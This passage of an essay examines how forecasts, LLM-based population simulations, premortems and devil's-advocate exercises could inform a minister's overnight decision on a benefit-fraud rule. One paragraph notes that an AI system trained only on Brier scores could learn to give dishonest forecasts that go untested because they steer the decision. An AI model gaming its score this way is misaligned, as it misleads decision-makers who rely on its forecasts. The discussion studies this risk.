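Individual lives are also hard to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, research teams used detailed surveys of thousands of American families to predict six later outcomes, including eviction. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that the best models scored only about 0.2 for several outcomes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. They barely beat very simple models. The review attributes the poor results partly to the long gap between the surveys and the outcomes, since many of the shocks that changed people's lives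 happened in between.

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) extended this kind of test to hundreds of outcomes. Its machine-learning method also had little advantage over a simple procedure.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that some outcomes are much more predictable than others, and that larger datasets with more informative questions might improve predictions, so it would be too strong to conclude that lives are inherently unpredictable. It accepts that predictions from the data researchers usually have are very likely to be poor, particularly for young people and marginalised groups. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which is about training language models to forecast, accepts that social systems are predictable only up to a limit, but notes that nobody knows where that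 limit is.

The minister needs to know only roughly how many claimants would be evicted, not which ones. The total is easier to forecast because errors about individuals partly cancel out across 90,000 people, so a forecast could predict individual cases badly and still get the total about right. But a recession or a court ruling would affect thousands of claimants at once, and errors about events like these don't cancel out.

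### Reactions to the plan and to the forecast

Any fraudsters the rule catches have been careless about addresses and bank details. Once fraudsters hear about the rule, they will make the details match. Honest people who have moved house won't, because they don't know that anything is wrong. Each time the ministry reruns the rule, it will probably catch fewer fraudsters, and a larger share of the people it flags will be genuine claimants, which a forecast based on last year's data would miss.

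The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that governments were choosing policies using economic models of how people had behaved under the old policies, even though people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Economists now call this objection the Lucas critique.

One of his examples was inflation. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, firms produce 0.5 percent more for every percentage point by which inflation exceeds what they expected. If they expect 2 percent, a year of 4 percent inflation raises output by 1 percent. An economist who looks at such years will find a reliable link between inflation and output, and might recommend keeping inflation at 4 percent permanently. But firms will come to expect 4 percent, and the extra output will disappear.

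Lucas accepted that econometric models were good at short-term forecasting, but he argued that this was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy. The same doubt applies to AI systems that score well on ordinary forecasting questions, since few of those questions test whether a system can predict the effects of changing the rules.

He was more hopeful about policies that people have discussed and understood, because their reactions follow a pattern that an outsider can learn. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must explain their plans to the public. An order that arrives overnight and without explanation leaves citizens uninformed. The minister may have a good reason for secrecy, since an announcement would also warn the gang.

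Forecasts can also change what happens. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such forecasts performative. In their example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The disability rule could have a similar effect. If an AI system marks a claimant as a probable fraud and the payments stop, the claimant could become unable to pay for a phone and miss the ministry's calls. An official could then take the silence as proof of fraud.

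A forecast can still be correct when people react to it. Suppose the ministry publishes a forecast of how many flagged people will appeal, and this encourages some of them to appeal. If the ministry forecasts x percent, 20 + 0.5x percent appeal. A forecast of 20 percent is wrong because it leads 30 percent to appeal, but a forecast of 40 percent leads exactly 40 percent to appeal. Economists call 40 a fixed point, and they have described correct public forecasts this way since 1954.

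A ministry that did not know the formula could still find the answer by trial and error. It would forecast 20 and observe 30, then forecast 30 and observe 35, getting closer to 40 each time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that such updating converges under certain conditions, including that people do not react too strongly to the forecast. If a high forecast instead discouraged people, because they expected a long queue, the actual share might be 100 − 1.5x. A forecast of 40 would still be correct, but a ministry that started at 30 would observe 55, then 17.5, then 73.75, moving further from 40 each time. Even when updating works, each round takes as long as people take to respond.

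In some cases no forecast can be right, because any forecast would make itself false. Such a forecast is called a self-defeating prophecy, the opposite of the self-fulfilling prophecy that the sociologist Robert Merton made famous in the 1940s. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with Covid. Suppose officials order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50 percent, and distancing always prevents one. Any forecast above 50 percent then leads to distancing and no large outbreak, while any other forecast leads to no distancing and a large outbreak.

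The solution is to make two forecasts, one for each decision. There will be a large outbreak without distancing but not with it, and both forecasts are correct whatever the officials choose. Boeken and colleagues show that this works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. It might therefore work for a private briefing to the minister. If the briefing leaks, claimants and criminals will respond to it directly, and the forecasts would have to allow for their decisions too.

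Scoring these forecasts can also reward dishonesty. Suppose an adviser knows that heavy losses are certain if the minister does nothing, and that signing the rule would cut the chance to 50 percent. If the adviser says so, the minister signs, and the adviser can expect a Brier score of 0.25. If the adviser instead says that heavy losses are certain either way, the minister sees no reason to sign, so the false claim about signing is never tested. The losses arrive, and the adviser gets a perfect score of 0.

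Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual scoring rules can't reliably prevent this. One of their remedies is to base part of the forecaster's reward on how well things turn out for the decision-maker. An AI system trained only to improve its Brier score could learn the same trick if its training included decisions that its forecasts influenced.

### Questions nobody thought to ask

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software sent more than 8 million Windows computers into a loop of restarts (TechTarget, *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*). CrowdStrike had tested its software and checked the update before releasing it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the fault got through.

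In February 2024, the company had added a new way to detect attacks. A definitions file listed 21 pieces of information for the software to examine, but the program supplied only 20. The mismatch was harmless while the 21st entry was a wildcard, which accepts anything, because the program then didn't need to look for the missing item. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard there, and so did the first live updates. On 19 July, one of two new updates required a specific value for the 21st entry. The program looked for it, read past the end of its list and crashed the computer.

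A separate checking program, the Content Validator, had examined the update first, but it passed the update because it also assumed there would be 21 inputs. CrowdStrike's *Falcon content update preliminary post incident report* adds that the company released the update because of its earlier tests, its trust in the validator and the success of previous updates. Each check had worked for the problems its designers had thought of, but none tested what would happen if the program needed the 21st input.

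After the July outage, CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and wrote tests that put a specific value in every field. It also began releasing updates in stages, first to a small trial and then to larger and larger groups of computers. After each stage it pauses for "bake-in time" to collect data on how the update is behaving, and it withdraws the update if it finds a problem. Staged release would probably have kept the outage small even if nobody had thought about the 21st input, because crashes are easy to notice.

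The case only partly supports the argument for delay. The fault was in the code from the start, and a careful reader, human or AI, could have found it by comparing 21 with 20. More than four months of live use had not revealed it. The missing safeguard was a trial of that update on a few real computers. Because the crashes came quickly, a few hours might have been enough.

The disability rule would need longer stages. A claimant who loses a payment tonight might miss the rent in three weeks and face eviction months later. If the ministry tried the rule on a small group and saw no evictions after a week, it would have learned very little about whether the rule causes them.

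### What better models could change

A defender of substitution can reply that better AI would deal with much of this. A system trained on accounts of hundreds of earlier crackdowns would probably predict at once that the gang will correct its addresses. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) holds that performative effects arise whenever a prediction concerns people, and describes methods that model their responses and adjust the forecast to match. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a forecast of the fastest route can become wrong when too many drivers follow it. A navigation app that can predict how many drivers will follow its advice could spread them over several roads.

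The app, though, learns from millions of journeys and can check its forecasts within the hour. The minister can learn from only a handful of earlier crackdowns, each in a different country or decade, and the gang may know about those too. Better models should still narrow the gap between the two kinds of forecast, especially for rules that resemble earlier ones.

AI may also be better than people at thinking of questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* suggests that language models may one day come up with possibilities that human forecasters miss, and an AI system could write 10,000 questions about the disability rule before midnight. Somebody still has to decide which ones matter and how to word them. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that language models' forecasting ability varied greatly with what the models were asked and how.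 The minister also can't tell whether the list leaves out the important question. A staged release can catch a failure nobody predicted, provided somebody notices it.

Better models help least with events that are still unsettled. Forethought expects AI to speed up research most in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and less where progress needs slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Evaluating the disability rule is also slow, because it requires finding out what happens to people who lose their income.

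Waiting reveals nothing if nobody is watching. If the ministry stops 10,000 payments a month and records only the money it saves, every stopped payment will look like a success, including those of people too ill to complain. After nine months, the minister would know no more than on the first evening, and the calculation above would count the delay as a loss with no benefit. To learn more, the ministry would have to visit some of the people it had cut off, or at least read their letters.

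AI could make this monitoring much better. It could work out in advance which signs would show that the rule was failing, then look for them every day in payment records, appeals and hospital admissions. It could also help design a trial on 500 flagged claims chosen at random. If harm is proportional to the number of people affected, an unsound rule that would lose 200 points across all 90,000 would lose only about 1 point in the trial. The ministry would learn fairly soon how many honest people the rule catches, but it would learn less about how criminals adapt, because the gang might never notice a trial that small.

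## Simulating the people a plan will affect

Even a trial on 500 claims would stop payments to some honest people. The ministry could first try the rule on imaginary claimants and see what they do. This is a simulation, which means running a model to see how people, institutions or opponents might respond to a plan. Planners have simulated crowds and traffic for decades, usually with agents that follow fixed rules. An agent based on a language model can also read the ministry's letter and write a reply.

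### How to build a simulated population

Each agent needs a description of a person. The simplest descriptions list a few facts such as age, gender, race and politics. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues collected far more detail by having an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, starting with the story of their lives. The same people also filled in long surveys. To create an agent, they put one person's transcript and survey answers into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

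Nobody can interview a whole country, so simulations of large populations usually use invented people. *SocioVerse2* (2026) describes a system that writes these personas and then matches them to official totals. Suppose 70 percent of the flagged claimants rent their homes but only half of the personas do. The program gives the renters more weight. This upsets the balance of ages, so the program adjusts the weights for age, then for renting again, and repeats this until both match. The simulation could still have too few renters over 60, because the program matches the totals for age and renting separately.

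If the agents affect one another, someone also has to decide what each agent can see, whom it can talk to and what happens when it acts. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes a simulated evacuation of a university graduation ceremony. A language model chose where each agent wanted to go and wrote its messages to friends. Ordinary software moved the agent around the stadium and kept it from walking through other people.

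The program repeats this cycle for as many steps as the planners want, then counts the results. The planners usually run it once with the plan and once without, and compare the two. As *SocioVerse2* acknowledges, the difference shows the plan's effect only under the model's assumptions.

The last stage is validation, checking the results against what real people did. Researchers often skip it. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review of 35 studies that used such agents. In 15 of them, researchers checked only whether the results seemed plausible.

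### A simulation of the disability rule

The ministry has files on all 90,000 flagged people, but no interviews. A typical prompt might describe a 58-year-old with severe arthritis who moved house in March, has a daughter who manages the bank account, and owes rent on the first of the month. The agent receives a letter explaining that the payments have stopped and that the claimant has three weeks to send proof of identity. The language model writes what this person does next. The software tracks the date and the bank balance, so if the money has run out by the first, the rent goes unpaid, and another agent, representing the landlord, decides how to respond.

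One *SocioVerse2* run, with 19,235 agents and 15 steps, needed about 275,000 calls to a language model. At the same rate, the ministry would need about 1.3 million calls, which it could make overnight.

The simulation might reveal that many agents would never reply because they had moved and the ministry had sent the letter to their old address. But it can reveal this only if the programmers have simulated postal delivery. If the software simply shows the letter to every agent, the minister will conclude that three weeks is plenty of time to reply.

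The simulation also can't show how many of the 90,000 people are committing fraud. Somebody has to write into each prompt whether the agent is honest, so the share of honest agents is whatever the ministry assumed.

### Predicting average reactions

Language models are good at predicting which of several messages will affect people most. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In experiments like these, different people see different messages, and researchers compare their answers. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as a series of imaginary Americans and made the same comparisons. Across 476 effects, the correlation between the simulated and real results was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect, which was at least as good as human forecasters managed.

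The 2026 journal version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, reports that the correlation stayed high for studies unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just reproducing results from its training data. In a second collection of 606 effects from very large studies, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

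A high correlation means the model ranks the effects well, but it can still get their size wrong. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary on the journal version that GPT-4's estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. If a friendlier letter gets 20 percentage points more replies from simulated claimants, the real gain might be nearer 10. The minister could reasonably use the simulation to choose between two letters, but it would be a poor way to estimate how many people will answer either one.

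Simulations also seem less reliable when people react differently from one another. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on another factor. For example, a warning might make most people reply but frighten anxious people into doing nothing.

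Most of this evidence comes from surveys, where people say what they think or would do. Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life, which is closer to the minister's problem. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested an automated system on 276 field experiments from the economics literature, and it predicted 78 percent of the outcomes correctly. It did worse on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, all of which could easily be involved in a letter accusing someone of benefit fraud.

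Newer systems are cheaper and somewhat better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes one that starts from conventional statistics and has a language model adjust them. It runs on a laptop and needs no interviews. On opinion surveys, it was right 84.3 percent of the time about the direction in which groups differed, compared with 76.8 percent for a statistical model. But it did worse than commercial models on new questions.

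*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) suggests that much of the remaining error will shrink. Across 85 language models, accuracy improved with the computing power used in training for most kinds of simulation, but not for imitating human biases such as risk aversion.

### Predicting individuals

Park and colleagues tested their agents on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, after removing the answers to those questions from the prompts. People don't always answer the same question in the same way, so the researchers asked the participants again two weeks later. These figures come from a revised version of the study that used Claude Opus 5.5:

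| Source of the prediction | Answers that matched the person's own |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Agent with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% |
| Agent with the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

An agent that had demographic facts about a person predicted that person's answers barely better than guessing one common answer for everyone. The interview helped a great deal, and most of that benefit remained when the researchers deleted 80 percent of each transcript, so a much shorter conversation might be enough.

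The ministry has little more than demographic facts. Even the full interviews did not help when Park and colleagues tested the agents on choices instead of opinions. The participants played five economic games for real money, deciding, for example, how much to share with a stranger. None of the agents predicted these choices better than the sample average. The agents behaved too much like the self-interested player in an economics textbook.

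Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found much weaker results for individuals. A "digital twin" is an agent meant to imitate one real person, and each twin in their study had that person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then answered the same questions in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation between their answers was only 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. On a measure of how close the answers were, the twins scored 0.748 out of 1, and agents with only demographic facts scored 0.746.

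The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they asked about different things. Park and colleagues mostly tested attitudes on topics such as politics, religion and family, which a life-story interview is likely to touch on. Peng and colleagues asked about unfamiliar things, such as hiring algorithms and shopping fees. Questions about a stopped benefit payment are more like these. Peng and colleagues also used an older model, GPT-4.1, but switching to newer ones, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve the overall results.

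Peng's twins also tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with a correct answer, while real people did not. A simulated claimant may therefore send the right form to the right place every time, and the minister would underestimate how many real claimants get stuck.

Simulated people are too similar to one another, and this error doesn't cancel out across the population as other errors about individuals might. In Peng's study, the twins' answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Park and colleagues found that agents given demographic facts had only 70 percent of the real spread in answers, and agents given interviews and surveys had 87 percent.

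Understating the spread matters whenever harm falls on the people at one extreme. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that claimants take an average of 20 days to reply to the ministry, with a standard deviation of 8 days, and the deadline is 32 days. If the times follow a bell curve, about 6,000 of the 90,000 claimants will miss it. A simulation with the right average but only 87 percent of the real spread would predict about 3,800, and one with 70 percent would predict about 1,400, less than a quarter of the true number.

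### Small and marginalised groups

A simulation can also be right about almost everyone but wrong about the people most at risk. Suppose 3,000 of the flagged claimants are seriously ill, and only 20 percent of them will answer the letter in time, compared with 85 percent of everyone else. A simulation that treats all flagged claimants alike predicts an 85 percent response rate. That is close to the true figure of 82.8 percent, but it implies that 450 of the seriously ill claimants will miss the deadline, when 2,400 will.

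The evidence on whether simulations are equally accurate for different groups is mixed. Peng's digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Bickley reports that GPT-4 did well across demographic groups in the survey experiments, though some differences in accuracy favoured white and Republican samples. Park and colleagues found that with interviews and surveys, the gap in accuracy between education groups fell from 6.9 to 2.7 percentage points, and the gap between income groups fell from 3.7 to 2.6. The remaining gaps were no larger than the differences in how consistently the groups answered the questions themselves.

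Better data about people can make a simulation fairer to them, but the ministry would have to collect it. Everyone in Park's study completed a two-hour interview in English, several surveys and a second round two weeks later. Someone too ill to open the post probably wouldn't have taken part.

Bigger models may not solve this either. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* predicts less reliable progress for populations that rarely appear in English text on the web. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) covers countries beyond the rich Western ones where most such research takes place, and reports that success on surveys carries over only weakly to other tasks.

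It can also be unclear what a correct simulation of such a group would look like. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that for some groups, including disabled people, there is no independent truth to check a simulation against, because past discrimination has shaped the historical records. The ministry's files, for instance, would show how many people appealed after earlier crackdowns, but not how many wanted to appeal but were too ill, or had given up on the ministry years before. If the programmers adjust the agents until they appeal as rarely as the files suggest, the simulation will match the data but fail to account for these people.

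### What planners learned from 13,000 agents

Li and colleagues worked with a university's emergency team for about 16 months. The team first wanted to know how rumours might spread after an official warning, so the researchers simulated 100 students talking online. The team was sceptical because it couldn't check the result. Much of the real conversation in an emergency would happen in private channels that the team couldn't see.

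They agreed to simulate an evacuation of the graduation ceremony instead, because it takes place every year and they could watch it. The next version had 500 agents in a simplified stadium. The planners immediately noticed what was missing, including aisles, bottlenecks, people with limited mobility and the volunteers who direct the crowd. The researchers added these and increased the number of agents to 3,000. The planners could now see that the worst collisions happened long before anyone reached an exit, and they used recordings of the simulation to train volunteers.

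Then the researchers attended the real ceremony in May 2025. More than half of the crowd were family and friends, and the worst congestion formed where students went to find them. The simulation had contained only students, each walking out alone. People who ran the event every year had reviewed it several times without noticing the omission. The researchers rebuilt the simulation with nearly 13,000 agents, including the families, and the planners judged that it now resembled an ordinary graduation.

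The team simulated emergencies only after that. Moving the volunteers, which the planners had originally favoured, made little difference. In a severe weather scenario, opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time to evacuate 80 percent of the agents by 23 percent. The team adopted new guidance for volunteers and separate procedures for different emergencies, and sent the exit proposal for a feasibility review.

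Nobody has tested these changes in a real emergency, and Li and colleagues don't present the simulation as a forecast. The simulation helped the planners notice things and explain them to others, which is useful, but it took more than a year and depended on watching an actual crowd. The minister has no equivalent of a routine graduation, but if the ministry regularly writes to claimants to confirm their details, it could check whether simulated claimants answer those letters about as often as real ones do.

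### Adding more agents and more conversation

Le and colleagues tested whether a simulation improves when each group has its own agent and the agents can argue. They used PolicyCast, a collection of 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses, and had language models predict whether a policy would help or harm groups such as chipmakers. For all three models they compared, a single prompt covering every group scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than separate agents for each group. Letting the agents read one another's answers and revise their own made almost no difference, and 20 rounds of conversation did not reliably help.

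More detail sometimes lowered a model's score. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 0.61 to 0.45 when it received rich profiles of the groups instead of just their names. Adding 16 examples of earlier policies with the correct answers raised it to 0.72. For the minister, a list of what happened after earlier crackdowns might be more useful than many detailed biographies.

The models tested were fairly old. The test's answer key came from published expert analyses, which another AI model had read and sorted, so the scores measure agreement with experts, who may have been wrong about the consequences.

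A result from Le and colleagues raises doubts about any simulation that gives agents a list of choices. They replayed 121 proposals that one agent had made and another had accepted. The second agent took the suggested action 5.8 percent of the time without the proposal, 35.5 percent after a full persuasive pitch, and 40.5 percent when the researchers merely listed the action as an option, without arguing for it. A simulation whose prompt mentions the right to appeal may therefore overestimate how many claimants will appeal, since some real claimants may never find out that the right exists.

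Conversation can also make agents agree too much. Le and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks of agents drifted towards consensus unless the researchers prompted them otherwise. In at least one simulation of political discussion, however, the agents sought out others who shared their views and became more polarised. If the result depends that much on the set-up, a minister who sees simulated claimants gradually accept the rule has learned very little about how real claimants would respond.

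Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, use simulation for a more modest purpose, which is to narrow down a long list of options. They start with short stories about harms from AI in the media, such as political manipulation. Members of the public suggested 31 ways to reduce that harm, which gives more than two billion possible combinations. For each combination it tries, the system has a language model rewrite the story as if those measures were in force. Another model, adjusted to match ratings by members of the public, judges how much less harmful the new story seems. The system then calculates a score:

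Score = α × reduction in harm − β × cost + γ × public support

The researchers estimated the costs themselves, and members of the public rated how much they supported each measure. A search procedure keeps the best combinations of measures, mixes them and repeats the process. The system picks a few cheap, popular measures when the weights are equal, and many more measures when harm reduction gets more weight. Choosing the weights (α, β and γ) is a political decision, which Barnett and colleagues leave to the people using the method. They also note that the system measures how harmful a story seems to readers, so it can suggest which policies deserve a closer look but can't show that they work.

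### Simulated opponents

The minister also has an opponent, the gang. Governments have long used war games to think about how an enemy might respond, and language models can now play the enemy as often as anyone likes.

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated players make the same mistakes as people in foreign-policy decisions. It repeated three experiments from a 2022 study in which people decided alone, in groups of equals, or as a leader with advisers. The experiments tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved, whether they see a harmful military incident as deliberate, and whether they dislike a proposal more because an adversary made it. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the participants' survey profiles and had it play the same roles.

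When the players decided alone, the simulated results agreed with the human ones in all three experiments. When they decided in groups, the effects were in the same direction as the human ones in five of six comparisons. This is encouraging, because a simulated opponent that never misjudged anything would be a poor substitute for a human one. The sizes of the effects were less reliable. Zhu and colleagues also discuss other research in which simulated groups settled on an answer sooner than human groups did.

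Zhu and colleagues note that GPT-4o is among the more restrained models in tests of foreign-policy preferences. A different model might therefore portray the same opponent as more aggressive, given the same facts.

The ministry would have no survey profiles of the gang. Peng's twins also tended to give socially acceptable answers, and they matched people less well on questions where such answers were tempting, so a simulated fraudster could easily be more honest than a real one. The simulation might still suggest a countermeasure that officials had missed, but it wouldn't give a trustworthy estimate of how likely the gang is to use it.

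### Whether a rough simulation is better than none

A defender of simulation can reply that the minister was not going to consult 90,000 people tonight, so the realistic alternative is to guess. A rough simulation takes little effort, harms nobody and might reveal that the letters are going to the wrong addresses. This is a good argument for running one, whether or not simulated complaints should be treated as real ones.

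It is a weaker argument for relying on the numbers. Peng and colleagues calculated that their twins' average answers were roughly as accurate as those from ten randomly chosen people. The averages were off by 0.352 standard deviations, which gives a squared error of about 0.12, close to the 0.1 expected from a sample of ten. The same rough calculation for Park's agents with interviews and surveys, whose averages were off by 0.16 standard deviations, gives the equivalent of about 39 people. The questions differed between the two studies, so the improvement may be smaller or larger than it looks.

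Adding agents doesn't fix this. A sample of 1,000 real people is much more accurate than a sample of ten, but a million agents built on the same language model will share its mistakes, so the result will only look more precise.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) draws a useful line here. Making agents more realistic, with better prompts or extra training, may be enough for exploring ideas, but it does not provide the statistical guarantees that researchers normally need to confirm a result. One way to get closer to such guarantees is to combine the simulation with a small sample of real people. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and in its simplest form it is a single correction:

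Estimate = simulated average for everyone + average of (real answer − simulated answer) in the sample

Suppose the simulation predicts that 85 percent of the flagged claimants will reply in time. The ministry writes to 200 of them, chosen at random, without stopping their payments. The simulation predicted that 84 percent of this group would reply, but only 72 percent do. Its prediction was 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all flagged claimants is 85 − 12 = 73 percent. If the simulation is good at predicting who will reply, this estimate is more precise than one based on the 200 claimants alone. Zhu and colleagues found that adding simulated answers sometimes improved an estimate from a human sample that overrepresented certain groups. According to Bickley, GPT-4's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone.

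The correction takes as long as the real people need to answer, which in this case is three weeks. If the minister insists on deciding tonight, officials could still telephone a few dozen claimants before running the agents. Some claimants might mention something nobody had thought to put in the prompts.

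## Red-teaming a plan before it starts

Telephoning a few claimants might reveal a problem by luck, but officials can also look for problems deliberately by red-teaming the plan. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* traces the name to American military war games, in which "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams". Many people now use the term for testing AI models, but *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) points out that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking, which is closer to attacking a plan.

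A red team needs the exact wording of the order and the facts and assumptions behind it. For the disability rule, that means the text the minister signed, a description of the two databases, the letter to claimants and the timetable. The team also needs to know what the minister would count as failure, because otherwise it can't tell whether the minister would consider cutting off 5,000 honest people a disaster or acceptable.

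Red-teaming produces a list of ways the plan could fail. A useful entry describes a sequence of events that someone can check, whereas "The rule may harm vulnerable people" is too vague to use. For example, a claimant moves house and informs one department but not the other, so the addresses no longer match, the payments stop, and the letter goes to the old address. The entry also includes an early warning sign, such as a pile of returned letters, and a possible change, such as ignoring mismatches for a year after a move. A forecaster can then estimate how often this would happen.

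### The premortem

In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein described the method in 2007, and Collins's *The premortem* sets out the steps. The leader briefs the team and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each person works alone to write down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally leave unsaid because of politeness or office politics. They take turns reading out one reason each until they have listed them all, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

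The minister's officials might imagine that it is next March and a court has struck down the rule. Explaining the failure would then be everybody's job, so a junior official who handles changes of address could mention mismatches caused by moving house without seeming disloyal. In one of Klein's real examples, a team member spoke up for the first time during the premortem, saying that software for planning air campaigns would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

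Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". The figure comes from Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), but Collins points out that in their study, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the extra ones could have been better or worse than the rest.

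According to Collins, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) studied overconfidence by having 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or listing only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. A drop in confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, as an angry minister may well be. The later rise could mean that the students had fixed the plan, or just that they had reassured themselves.

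Better evidence on quality comes from Gallop and Bischoff (2016), whose experiment Collins also describes. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. An expert panel judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed more effective changes. They were also better at spotting serious risks that the people on the real project had missed.

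This result supports the case for substitution. If 45 minutes is enough to find such risks, nobody needs nine months to find them, and the minister could hold a premortem tonight, even without AI. But Gallop and Bischoff's participants were experienced, and the officials available tonight may know very little about how claimants live.

The method also has supporters outside the laboratory. EFCOG, a group of contractors for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of work at the Savannah River nuclear site and strongly favoured the technique, though the people who made this judgement had chosen to use it.

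### The appointed devil's advocate

A devil's advocate is someone asked to argue against a proposal. According to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the Catholic Church created the role in 1587 to test candidates for sainthood, in a process that could take decades or centuries. The minister could give a senior official the same job for an hour.

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, doubted that playing devil's advocate works as well as real disagreement. In an experiment that began in 1998, she and three graduate students had people discuss compensation for an injured person. Participants sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, so the researchers could script everything the other group members appeared to write. Every participant favoured a low award. In some groups, another member argued for a high one, either sincerely or as a devil's advocate,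 with the same arguments in both cases.

Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides fairly evenly. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original view, as if the exercise had helped them convince themselves.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether it helps to know what the devil's advocate really thinks. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. One member, who was working for the researchers, typed the same prewritten objections every time. What varied was what the others knew about this person:

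- a sincere dissenter, who believed the objections
- a devil's advocate whose real opinion nobody knew
- a devil's advocate who was known to disagree with the objections
- a devil's advocate who was known to believe them

The participants then wrote down as many solutions to the problem as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter came up with more solutions, and more creative ones. None of the three devil's advocates had this effect, including the one who believed the objections. That person differed from the sincere dissenter only in that the experimenter had asked for the objections.

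In an interview with Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people find it hard to argue properly with someone who is pretending to disagree, whereas a person who really disagrees is "like a smack on the head". However, her experiments measured thoughts and solutions on tasks that had no correct answer for the group to find.

Roberto (2012) reports an experiment that did have one. Groups had to solve a mystery, and no member began with all the clues. Groups with an appointed devil's advocate did much better than groups without one. This is compatible with Nemeth's results, because Roberto compared the devil's advocate with no dissent, while Nemeth was mainly interested in how it compared with sincere dissent. Roberto's devil's advocates could also ask questions that brought out clues the others were holding, which Nemeth's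 scripted dissenter could not do. An official playing devil's advocate for the minister might achieve most by asking everyone in the room what else could make two addresses differ.

Red-teaming a plan well also takes time. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions but took longer to finish than groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes a rival plan.

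Nemeth told Schlitz about an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, that comes close to producing real dissent on demand. After the firm decides to buy a share, someone spends several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong and then has to answer questions about it. An AI system could write that memo in minutes, but then nobody at the firm would spend days thinking about how they might be wrong.

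### An AI critic that attacks many times

An AI critic can carry out a premortem or play devil's advocate, and it can do so hundreds of times before the minister goes to bed. The ministry might set it up like this:

1. The AI restates the plan in its strongest fair form, so that it attacks the plan itself and not some clumsy wording.
2. The program starts many separate runs. One takes the part of the gang, and others look at the rule as a judge, a landlord or a clerk in a benefits office would. No run sees what the others have written.
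3. Each run assumes that the plan has failed and writes the story of how it happened.
4. The program merges duplicates, and further runs try to refute each objection that is left.
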